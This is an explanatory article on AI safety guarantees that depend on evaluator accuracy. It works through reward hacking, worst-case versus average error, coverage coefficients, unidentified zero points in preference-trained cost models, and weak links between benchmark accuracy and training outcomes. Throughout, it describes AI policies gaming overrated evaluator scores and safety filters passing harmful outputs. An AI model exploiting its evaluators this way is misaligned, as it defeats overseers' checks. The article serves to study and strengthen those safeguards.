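# What safety guarantees conditional on evaluator accuracy are worth

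## What a guarantee conditional on an evaluator says

In AI safety, a conditional guarantee is a proven limit on the harm or loss a system can cause, which holds if the evaluator scoring the system's behaviour is accurate to within a stated margin. Designers can seldom directly measure what they want (the true objective), such as honest answers or a robot that injures nobody, so they use an evaluator as a stand-in. The evaluator might be a model trained to predict human ratings, a filter that blocks dangerous actions, a person who approves or rejects outputs, or a second AI system acting as judge.

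Safety proofs that assume an accurate evaluator appear in work on training language models, controlling robots safely and keeping AI systems open to human correction. The mathematics is usually sound, but the guarantee applies to a real system only if the evaluator is as accurate as the proof assumes. Showing this is often much harder than proving the theorem.

### Policies, rewards and evaluators

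Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One policy is to heat whenever the room is below 70°F.

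The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, and the horizon is the number of decisions in the run. Many problems also have a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step until it arrives. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. The value of a policy is its average return.

Nobody can write down the reward for a helpful conversation as they can for a thermostat, so developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of several responses is better, and use them to fit a reward model, which assigns a score to any response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The language model before this last step is called the reference policy. A simpler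 method, best-of-N, leaves the language model unchanged. It draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score.

Both methods push towards high scores, but a behaviour can score well while serving the true objective badly. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they call such a behaviour an exploit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which an evaluator is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true objective. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house of three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. An evaluator that counts only the attic gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. An evaluator that counts the attic and the bedroom never reverses the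 owner's ranking, even though it ignores the kitchen.

The problem also affects evaluators other than learned reward models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) surveys hacking of AI judges, programs such as unit tests, and models fitted to human ratings. It traces all of this hacking to scores that carry less information than the objective they replace.

Ruling out every reversal is an unrealistic standard. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the robot may follow any policy, including randomised ones, an evaluator meets this standard only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if either the evaluator or the true objective is indifferent between all policies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call this "clearly too restrictive". Conditional guarantees instead let the evaluator misrank policies but limit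 the resulting loss.

### The parts of the guarantee

In general, the guarantee is that if the evaluator's error is at most ε for every policy in a set Π, then the loss is at most some function of ε. The number ε is the margin, the largest error the proof allows. "Loss" may mean value forgone, expected cost or the probability of an accident.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) gives a recent example, a filter for the experiences from which an agent learns. When the agent's reward model fails to predict the reward of a new experience, the filter forecasts two policies, one trained with the experience and one without it. It scores both and admits the experience only if including it does not lower the score. The evaluator is the agent's learned estimate of return. The true objective is the return under the reward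 the designers intended, which the agent never observes. The margin ε is in units of return and must hold over a set of policies that contains both forecasts. The conclusion is that an admitted experience leaves the forecast policy at most 2ε worse on the true objective than it would have been without that experience.

The theorem's worth depends on each of these parts. A margin of 0.05 is tight if returns range from 0 to 1000 but loose if they range from 0 to 0.1. Requiring accuracy on two policies is far less demanding than requiring it on every policy an agent might ever reach, but the two policies here change with every new experience, so the requirement grows over a training run. Opryshko and colleagues say a small margin ε is "not guaranteed in general", though they expect initial training on data free of hacking to help.

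It is reasonable to state results this way. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), which proposes a framework for estimating misalignment across simulated scenarios, describes its results as bounds under stated assumptions. It counts this as a strength because stating the assumptions lets people audit them. That seems right, as long as someone does audit them.

### The simplest case, proved

Write V(π) for the true value of a policy π and S(π) for the evaluator's estimate of it. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every policy in the set. Let b be the truly best policy and c the policy with the highest score, which is the one that the designers will deploy. Then c is at most 2ε worse than b. The proof takes three steps:

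1. V(b) ≤ S(b) + ε, because the evaluator underrates b by at most ε.
2. S(b) ≤ S(c), because c has the highest score.
3. S(c) ≤ V(c) + ε, because the evaluator overrates c by at most ε.

Chained together, these give

V(b) ≤ S(b) + ε ≤ S(c) + ε ≤ V(c) + 2ε.

Yin, Bai and Wang use this argument to choose a policy from recorded data in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) contains the same argument with an allowed error of ε/2, which gives a loss of ε. A reader comparing two theorems should first check the allowed error in each, since "within ε" in one paper and "within 2ε" in another can be the same result.

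Now take ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with four invented policies. The last column matters only later.

| Policy | True value | Score | Error | Score after one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.78 | +0.04 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 | 0.95 |

Every error is within the margin. The evaluator scores B highest, so the designers deploy it instead of A and lose 0.06, which is within the guaranteed limit of 0.10. No smaller limit can be guaranteed from the same assumption. Suppose a policy worth 0.80 and a policy worth 0.70 both score 0.75. Both errors are within the margin, but the scores tie, so the designers may pick the worse policy and lose the full 0.10.

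### Where the proof uses the margin

The middle step holds for any scores, however inaccurate. The argument uses the margin at two policies, b and c, and nobody knows which policies these are when the evaluator is tested.

This is a more serious problem for c than for b. Which policy is best doesn't depend on the evaluator, but c is by definition the policy with the highest score, so the evaluator's mistakes affect which policy it is. A policy can score highest because it is good or because it is overrated, so the top-scoring policy tends to be worth less than its score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Without the margin at c, the last step in the chain fails, because S(c) can be arbitrarily high while V(c) is arbitrarily low.

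Suppose engineers test the evaluator on policies A, B and C and correctly find that every error is below 0.05. These results establish nothing about D, and if D scores highest, its error is the only one that still matters much. Yin and colleagues make the same point about their own field, where most earlier work estimated the value of one policy fixed in advance. Such an estimate gives no useful bound for learning, because the learned policy depends on the data.

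They respond by requiring accuracy for every policy at once, which is achievable in their setting. The recorded data contain the true rewards, so with enough recorded runs the error shrinks for all policies together, provided the policy that generated the data had some chance of visiting every situation that any policy can reach. An evaluator in RLHF can't be made accurate this way, because more scores from the same reward model add no information about the true objective.

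Another option is to wait until c is known and then test it. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes the Seldonian framework as doing this for specified constraints on behaviour, by assessing the selected candidate on independent data not used in the selection. This replaces a requirement on all policies with a check on one. But the check must measure the true objective, or something much closer to it than what the evaluator measured.

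### One badly overrated policy

In the last column of the table, only D's score changes. It is now 0.95, perhaps because the evaluator mistakenly rewards some pattern that D produces. D now ranks first, so the designers deploy a policy worth 0.10 when they could have deployed one worth 0.80.

The theorem is still true, but its assumption now requires ε = 0.85, so it guarantees only that the loss is at most 1.70. Since no loss on this scale can exceed 1, the bound is vacuous and would hold whatever the system did.

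A mistake of similar size in the other direction can be harmless. If the evaluator had scored A at 0.10 instead of 0.76, and D correctly, the choice would still have fallen on B and the loss would still have been 0.06. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, turned this asymmetry into a theorem. They bound the loss by the sum of two terms:

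- the smallest value, over all policies, of the policy's true shortfall from the best plus the amount by which the evaluator underrates it;
- the largest amount by which the evaluator overrates any policy.

The first term is small as long as the evaluator scores at least one near-best policy fairly, but the second is small only if the evaluator doesn't overrate any policy in the set by much.

The paper's worked example has 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The first gives 1 with probability 0.99, and each of the others does so with probability 0.01. The data contain 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of each of the others, and the evaluator scores each action by its average reward so far. About ten of the 999 bad actions will give 1 on their only trial and so have an average of 1, while the good action will have an average of about 0.99. Choosing the highest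 average therefore picks a bad action almost every time, at a loss of 0.98 in expected reward. Yet the evaluator's average error over all 1,000 actions is only about 0.02, well below the 0.05 that seemed safe earlier.

Buckman and colleagues answer the objection that this is contrived. They argue that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations, and that real data often come from a few similar policies, so most policies are in the position of the 999. They also concede that the bound will not be tight in every environment, and experiments by Opryshko and colleagues support this. In five of seven tasks, agents trained against a frozen reward model without the filter did as well as agents trained on the true reward. But in one run with a simulated legged robot, the predicted return climbed far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed, which shows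 that a reward model good enough for most purposes can still contain a case like D.

### Questions to put to any such proof

The 2ε argument is short enough to check quickly. Longer proofs rely on the same assumption, but it is harder to find among the extra steps. Readers can find it by asking the following questions in order.

1. Which error does the proof bound, and over which cases? The argument above needs the worst-case error, the largest gap anywhere in the set. An average error, the typical gap over some sample, will not do in its place.

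2. How did anyone measure that error? Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied training against an automatic checker that passes or fails each response. They proved that the complete training record has the same statistical distribution whether or not the checker is passing wrong answers. Evidence about the error has to come from outside, for instance from audits that establish which accepted answers are correct.

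3. How much optimisation took place after the measurement? An audit before training measures how much wrong output a checker accepts, and as *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out, that is a different quantity from what a policy learns by training on it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, reports the same problem for one family of statistical failure detectors, whose guarantees hold for a frozen policy and weaken for a policy trained against the detector.

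4. What do the errors correlate with? An evaluator that is wrong about a scattering of mediocre policies costs little. The same amount of error concentrated on exploits can cost nearly everything.

5. Over how many decisions must the guarantee hold? The 2ε bound covers one choice between policies. A bound that looks tight for a single action may be vacuous over a horizon of a thousand.

6. What happens if the assumption is false? Some bounds loosen gradually as the error passes the margin. Others give way at once, and then the safety of the system rests on whatever else the designers put in place.

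## Which error the proof assumes, and over which cases

The condition on the evaluator's accuracy may be in the theorem itself, in a numbered assumption several pages earlier, or in the definition of ε. Readers should look for four things in it:

- whether ε is a worst-case error or an average error;
- what the evaluator must score accurately, such as single outputs, states or whole policies;
- for an average error, which distribution the cases come from;
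- whether the scores themselves must be right, or only their order.

A proof's notation largely shows which error it assumes, and over which cases. The symbols "max" and "sup", and the words "uniformly" and "for all", mark a worst-case error. An expectation sign, E, marks an average error, and its subscript gives the distribution of cases.

### Five assumptions compared

*PoEM* (2026) describes how to combine existing policies to predict the policy that reinforcement learning will produce. One of its results assumes that an estimated reward is within ε of the target reward on every prompt and response. Replacing one reward with the other then changes any policy's value by at most ε, because that value is an average over the policy's outputs and the two rewards differ by at most ε on each output. However, the method measures an average over a set of calibration responses, which can't confirm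 that the assumption holds for every prompt and response.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume much less. For each prompt, they define ε² as the average squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward over the reference policy's responses. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, average over prompts as well, using the distribution that supplied the reward model's training data. An evaluator that is exact on 99% of prompts and wrong by 0.5 on every response to the other 1% has a root mean squared error of 0.05 across all prompts, but 0.5 on each prompt in that 1%.

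*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) requires only that the reward model usually picks the better of two responses. The single-round theorem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) is more demanding. It assumes a worst-case error, although the paper's abstract mentions mean squared error.

| Work | Type of error | Cases | What must be right |
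|---|---|---|---|
| *PoEM* | Worst-case | Every prompt and response | Scores, up to a constant for each prompt |
| Nayebi | Worst-case | Every history of one round | Scores |
| Huang and colleagues | Average (squared) | Reference policy's responses to one prompt | Scores |
| Tang and colleagues | Average (squared) | Prompts and responses from the reward model's training distribution | Scores |
| Sriraman and Block | Average | Pairs of the reference policy's responses to one prompt | Order |

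An evaluator that is within ε on every output is also within ε on every policy's average score. But it can be accurate on one policy's average while being wrong about individual outputs, because errors can cancel. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, and the evaluator overrates one by 0.3 and underrates the other by 0.3. Its estimate of the policy's average score is exact. If further training then moves all the probability to the overrated response, the error becomes 0.3.

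### How far average and worst-case error can part

Suppose the reference policy chooses among 10,000 outputs with equal probability. The evaluator overrates one of them by 1 and scores the rest correctly. The average squared error is 1/10,000, so the root mean squared error is 0.01, while the worst-case error is 1. A policy that always gives the overrated output has an expected error of 1, a hundred times the root mean squared error that testers would report.

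An average error does place some limit on each output. Write e(y) for the evaluator's error on output y, and p for the probability that the reference policy produces y. That output alone contributes p·e(y)² to the average squared error, so p·e(y)² ≤ ε², and therefore

|e(y)| ≤ ε/√p.

With ε = 0.01 and p = 10⁻⁸, the limit is 100, which is vacuous on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the formula is informative only when p exceeds ε², which is one in 10,000 here. Almost no long response from a language model is that probable. For example, a 200-word response in which each word has probability one half given the words before it has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

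The formula is more useful when applied to a class of outputs, such as all responses that explain how to make a certain poison. If the class has total probability p, the root mean squared error within it is at most ε/√p. This is still discouraging for safety work, because designers want the reference policy to produce dangerous outputs rarely, and the more rarely it does, the looser the bound on the evaluator's error for those outputs.

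### Carrying an average error to another policy

A guarantee for a trained system depends on the evaluator's error on the outputs of the trained policy, π, but the assumption usually covers its error on the outputs of the reference policy, π₀. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two errors. Under this inequality, the average of a product is at most the root mean square of one factor times the root mean square of the other.

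Let w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y), the number of times more often the new policy produces y than the reference policy does. The derivation has three steps:

1. The expected error under the new policy is Σ π(y)·|e(y)|, which equals Σ π₀(y)·w(y)·|e(y)|. This rewrites it as an average over the reference policy's outputs.
2. By Cauchy–Schwarz, that average is at most √(Σ π₀(y)·w(y)²) × √(Σ π₀(y)·e(y)²).
3. The second square root is ε. The sum inside the first equals Σ π(y)·w(y), the average of w over the new policy's own outputs. Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient C as this average.

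The result is

expected error under π ≤ √(C·ε²) = ε√C.

If the two policies are identical, C is 1. If the new policy produces only outputs from a set that the reference policy produces 1% of the time, and keeps their relative proportions, C is 100. With ε = 0.05, the limit is then 0.5, half of a 0 to 1 scale. Sriraman and Block note that best-of-N can't make any output more than N times as likely, so its C is at most N. If the new policy produces an output that the reference policy never produces, C is infinite and the inequality gives no limit.

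The next table has three invented responses and two evaluators, each with a root mean squared error of 0.05 under the reference policy.

| Response | Reference probability | New probability | Error of evaluator 1 | Error of evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.053 |
| Uncommon | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |

Here C is about 64, so the expected error under the new policy is at most 0.05 × 8 = 0.40. Evaluator 1 reaches this limit because all of its error is on the response that the new policy favours. Evaluator 2 has an expected error of about 0.005. Testers who know only the average error and C can't tell which evaluator they have.

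Huang and colleagues proved that, in general, no method that selects responses using the reward model can avoid the dependence on C. For any such method, and any achievable C of at least 16, they construct a case with average error ε in which the method does worse than some policy with coverage coefficient at most C. The shortfall is at least a quarter of √(C·ε²), which is 0.125 when ε = 0.05 and C = 100.

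The limit ε√C holds for every policy at once, including one selected for its high score, so it can replace the margin in the 2ε argument. If the best policy and the selected one both have C = 100 and ε is 0.05, the guarantee limits the loss to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is the full width of the scale.

### What C leaves out, and how papers define it

Developers who use RLHF usually control a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the natural logarithm of w over the new policy's outputs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) includes an inequality that connects C to the KL divergence, C ≥ e^KL in the present notation. A KL divergence of 6 therefore implies a C of at least 403. With ε = 0.05, the limit on the expected error is then above 1, so the bound is vacuous for any policy whose KL divergence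 from the reference policy is 6 or more.

C can be large even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose the new policy gives one particular response 1% of the time, the reference policy gives it with probability 10⁻¹⁰, and the two otherwise behave alike. The KL divergence is about 0.17, but C is about a million and the limit is 50.

In this case the inequality is part of the problem. If scores run from 0 to 1, the strange response adds at most 0.01 to the expected error and the remaining outputs add at most 0.05, so bounding them separately gives a limit of 0.06. Sriraman and Block use the same idea in their proofs, where they cap w at a threshold M and add a separate term for the probability that the cap removes. The improvement is more useful for average quality than for safety, since a 1% rate of catastrophic responses would be intolerable in most uses.

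Papers define coverage differently, which matters when comparing them. Tang and colleagues define their coefficient as the square root of the quantity used here, so a value of 10 in their paper corresponds to 100 in Huang's. Sriraman and Block use "coverage" for the share of a policy's outputs on which w is at least M.

Tang and colleagues also show how a change in prompts raises the limit on the expected error. In the notation used here, C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the prompts in the reward model's training data and 20% of those in deployment. The prompt factor is then 0.2²/0.01 + 0.8²/0.99, or about 4.6. If the policy factor is 100, the upper bound on C is about 465, and with ε = 0.05 the limit on the expected error rises from 0.5 to 1.08.

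### Why comparisons leave the zero point open

All of this takes for granted that ε has a value someone could find. For most reward models that is doubtful, because the training data contain only raters' choices between responses to the same prompt, and no true scores. Developers usually fit these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, under which a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

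σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 between two responses' scores gives a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Because the formula uses only the gap, adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves this. The constant can differ between prompts, because raters don't compare responses to different prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) states more generally that comparisons determine scores up to a constant only among items that comparisons connect. A trained network assigns a definite score to every response, but the comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt.

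Suppose a safety filter blocks any response with a cost above 0. There are two prompts, one asking for a cake recipe and the other for a poison.

| Prompt | Response | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | A | −3 | −3 |
| Cake | B | −2 | −2 |
| Poison | A | 1 | −2 |
| Poison | B | 2 | −1 |

The learned costs reproduce every preference probability exactly and rank every pair correctly, but the filter still passes both poison recipes. No number of additional comparisons of the same kind would expose the error.

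The missing constant is harmless when the task is to choose between responses to one prompt, because it raises the value of every policy on that prompt by the same amount and doesn't change which is best. Huang and colleagues hold that developers can reduce the squared error by fitting a reward model to preference data, while Tang and colleagues describe that error as typically not directly observable from preference labels. It helps to reconcile these claims that Huang's guarantee compares two policies on the same prompt, so the constant cancels. The constant remains when a safety threshold compares a score with a fixed number, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises adding a separate calibration step before using such scores to decide which outputs are safe.

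Even the gaps between rewards are hard to learn when they are large. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) bounds the error in rewards learned from comparisons, after subtracting each prompt's average score, and the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. This happens because σ flattens as the gap grows. With a gap of 5, the worse response wins about 7 times in 1,000, and with a gap of 8, about 3 times in 10,000. Raters would have to judge the same pair hundreds of times to tell these two gaps apart.

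Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that what unlimited comparisons would reveal depends on the raters' mistakes. If raters always choose the better option, the comparisons reveal only the order, because the choice is the same whether that option is better by 0.01 or by 10. If raters err exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, their error rate also reveals the size of the gap. The comparisons then also determine the zero point if they include an empty sequence of actions, whose return is 0 by definition. Skalse and colleagues stress that these results rely on infinite data and on the precise form of the noise, which real raters are unlikely to match.

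### Assuming only the right order

Since comparisons mainly provide a ranking, Sriraman and Block propose measuring the evaluator's error by ranking alone. They draw two responses from the reference policy and record how often the evaluator and the true reward disagree about which is better, counting a tie in only one of them as half a disagreement. Doubling every score leaves this error unchanged, as it should, because doubling doesn't change which response best-of-N selects. It does change the squared error, which can be arbitrarily large even when the ranking error is zero.

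They also question whether a true numerical reward exists if people only ever make comparisons. If it doesn't, there are no true scores for an evaluator to be within a margin of. This is a serious objection to many theorems in this field, but a theorem can avoid it by making an assumption about how the evaluator orders options instead.

The trade-off is a weaker conclusion. Sriraman and Block bound the shortfall in win rate, which is how often the selected response beats a reference response. They show that a small ranking error gives no comparable guarantee for expected true reward. Suppose a policy wins 99% of comparisons by 0.005 and loses the other 1% by 1. Its win rate is 0.99, but its average reward is about 0.005 lower than the reference's. Win rate may be a fair measure of chat quality, but it is a poor measure of safety because it counts a catastrophic loss the same as a slightly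 clumsy sentence.

### How Safe RLHF fixes the zero point

Developers who need an absolute threshold can instead ask raters to label each response safe or unsafe. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safe RLHF*, where they trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. Annotators first labelled each response, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

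The cost model learns from both kinds of judgement. One term of its objective trains it to give the more harmful response of a pair the higher cost, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and further terms train it to give unsafe responses a cost above 0 and safe responses a cost below 0. Dai and colleagues interpret these further terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that lies on the boundary and costs 0. The model's probability that a response is more harmful than the imaginary one is σ(cost), and the label "unsafe" or "safe" records whether it is. Every prompt has such an imaginary response, so the labels remove the unknown constant for each prompt. In the poison example, the label "unsafe" would push both learned costs above 0.

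Developers can now test the zero point. On held-out data, the cost models from the three rounds of training put 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of responses on the correct side of zero, and ranked between 74% and 76% of pairs correctly. These figures are averages over a particular test set, and they don't provide a margin, because a harmful response that scores −0.1 counts as one mistake, the same as one that scores −4.

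Zero is also a lenient threshold. If the costs are well calibrated, a response with a cost of 0 has an even chance of being harmful. Limiting that chance to 1% would require a threshold of about −4.6.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the comparisons outweigh the labels. Six responses to a prompt yield 15 pairs but only six labels, and the paper gives an example of a response labelled safe that the cost model scores at 0.80, on the unsafe side. The example shows that the two signals can conflict in practice, but the count overstates the imbalance. In the training objective that Dai and colleagues print, each pair includes both of its labels, so the 15 comparisons come with 30 label terms. The two signals are also compatible in principle, since a model can rank two safe responses while keeping both costs below zero. Dai and colleagues also tried a plain safety classifier as the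 source of costs, and it was much less effective at reducing harm.

A cost threshold of 0 means little unless 0 is tied to a judgment of which responses are harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) counts responses with a cost above 0 as harmful and describes a cost model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on harmfulness preferences. If those comparisons were the only training signal, the data did not determine where 0 lies, and high statistical confidence that the average cost is below 0 would not show that the responses are safe.

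Safe RLHF constrains the average cost over all responses, so even a cost model whose zero correctly separates safe responses from unsafe ones doesn't guarantee that each response is safe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation", in which nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9.

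## Estimating the evaluator's error in practice

A conditional guarantee requires a value for ε, which developers can get only by comparing the evaluator with a more reliable judge, usually a person, on a limited set of cases. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so most of the methods below get more information from a small number of them, each by making an extra assumption.

### Agreement with held-out labels

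Developers usually train the evaluator on some of their labelled examples and count how often its choices match the labels on the rest. Public benchmarks test reward models from many developers in a similar way. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones. A reward model passes if it scores the good one highest, so random scores would pass 25% of the time. The best of more than 100 reward models averaged 84.1%. It passed 96.7% of the safety prompts but only 66.3% of those that tested precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

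The safety domain has 450 prompts, so 96.7% corresponds to about 15 failures. Given sampling error alone, the underlying failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 5%. This rate is an average error in ranking, so it is closer to Sriraman and Block's assumption than to any assumption about scores. It still doesn't quite fit their theorem, which needs pairs of responses from the reference policy. Malik and colleagues took responses from 20 different models and produced some of the bad ones on purpose, for instance by instructing a model to make subtle factual errors.

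A pass rate doesn't give a margin in units of score, and neither do the accuracy figures for Safe RLHF's cost models. Calibration comes closer to giving one. A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 90% of the responses it gives a 90% chance of being best really are best. The expected calibration error is the average gap between probability and frequency. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures this error on RewardBench 2 and finds that well-calibrated reward models also tend to be accurate, though the correlation is imperfect. Calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model that gives each of four responses a 25% chance is perfectly calibrated on this benchmark but can't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

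### Benchmark accuracy and the result of training

Developers use benchmarks to choose an evaluator to optimise against, and for best-of-N, a high benchmark score largely predicts a good outcome. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests. The quality of a model's picks correlated with its benchmark score at 0.87.

The link is much weaker for training. The same team trained a language model against 17 reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for the last step of RLHF. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained.

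Other experiments also suggest that an evaluator's benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to the results of training with it. *R-Align* (2026) compares two evaluators with similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily during training with both, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training against a reward model with 7 billion parameters raised the reward largely by making answers longer, while answer lengths stayed stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. That report calls benchmark scores a useful proxy but gives more weight to a reward model's vulnerability to hacking. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation, among the top models, between scores on the original RewardBench and results after RLHF.

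*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) was designed to do better for evaluators that must match individual users' tastes. Its ranking of reward models has a rank correlation of 0.37 with their ranking after PPO, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The two competing benchmarks have correlations of 0.03 and 0.14.

This is partly because accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors don't harm training and some help it. It proposes accuracy measures that weight each error by its harm. These usually predict results better, although the correlation can still be weak.

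Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a policy learns slowly when the evaluator gives its outputs nearly equal scores. An evaluator that scores three responses 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may rank them perfectly and still provide almost no training signal. A less accurate evaluator with wider gaps can produce a better policy in the same time. This finding concerns usefulness more than safety, since a policy that learns slowly from an evaluator is also slow to exploit it.

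Accuracy still matters. Malik and colleagues call it a prerequisite for good training, which fits their results at the low end of the scale.

### Errors in the ground truth

No evaluator should reach 100% agreement, because the labels contain mistakes. Suppose two raters answer a question with two options, each is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

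a² + (1 − a)².

If they agree 77% of the time, a is about 0.87. An evaluator that never made a mistake would then match one rater's labels only 87% of the time and appear to have an error rate of 13%. An evaluator that was wrong 5% of the time, independently of the rater, would match 83% and appear to have an error rate of 17%.

Mistakes in the labels can also hide the evaluator's errors. An evaluator trained on a rater's judgements may learn the rater's mistakes. If it agreed with the rater on every case, its measured error would be zero, but it would still be wrong on the 13% of cases the rater got wrong.

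A simple limit covers both situations. The evaluator can be wrong only where it disagrees with the label or where the label itself is wrong. So if d is the rate of disagreement and b is the error rate of the labels,

evaluator's error rate ≤ d + b.

Even perfect agreement with the labels therefore cannot justify a margin smaller than b. Comparing the evaluator with more labels of the same quality reduces sampling error but does not reduce b. Reducing b requires better labels, for example from raters with more time, more expertise or access to facts that settle the question.

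Many ground-truth labels now come from models. For the 475 factuality prompts in RewardBench 2, two language models judged whether each response was accurate, and Malik and colleagues kept those on which the two agreed, with spot checks. In the safety and mathematics domains, the researchers verified every example by hand, so those labels deserve more trust. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests AI judges of code quality on 54 cases. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that most of its agreement figures therefore measure agreement with a model. All its judges and agents also belong to one model family, so some of the agreement could come from shared mistakes.

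### Judging research, where experts disagree

The label problem is hardest when no later event shows who was right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Since nobody knew which proposals would turn out well, it used experienced researchers' preferences as ground truth. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

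Before discussion, researchers' preferences between two proposals matched only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement over all judgements was 49%. It was 68% among judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, and 83% when that researcher's scores also differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, though few pairs met both conditions. Baig and colleagues applied both filters to a larger pool, which included pairs of proposals written for different prompts, and obtained a benchmark of 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, in which one other researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

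In transcripts of the discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from differing expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, 21% from different weights on importance, tractability and novelty, and 17% from one researcher misreading the proposal. More careful reading would remove the misreadings, but when researchers weigh the criteria differently, there may be no single true label to recover.

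The filters also change the distribution of cases by keeping only pairs on which an expert felt sure and saw a wide gap. An evaluator in use would also face the other pairs, for which the experts' own labels carry little information.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. If all 19 models for which Baig and colleagues reported scores had guessed independently at random, the best would still have scored about 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess. As it reasoned for longer, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder format where it scored one proposal at a time. The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance.

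Some of the errors behind the 60% also appear to be systematic. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 same-prompt pairs right. When two proposals answered the same prompt, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. A developer who used such a model to filter proposals would get many that answered the prompt directly, whether or not they were good research.

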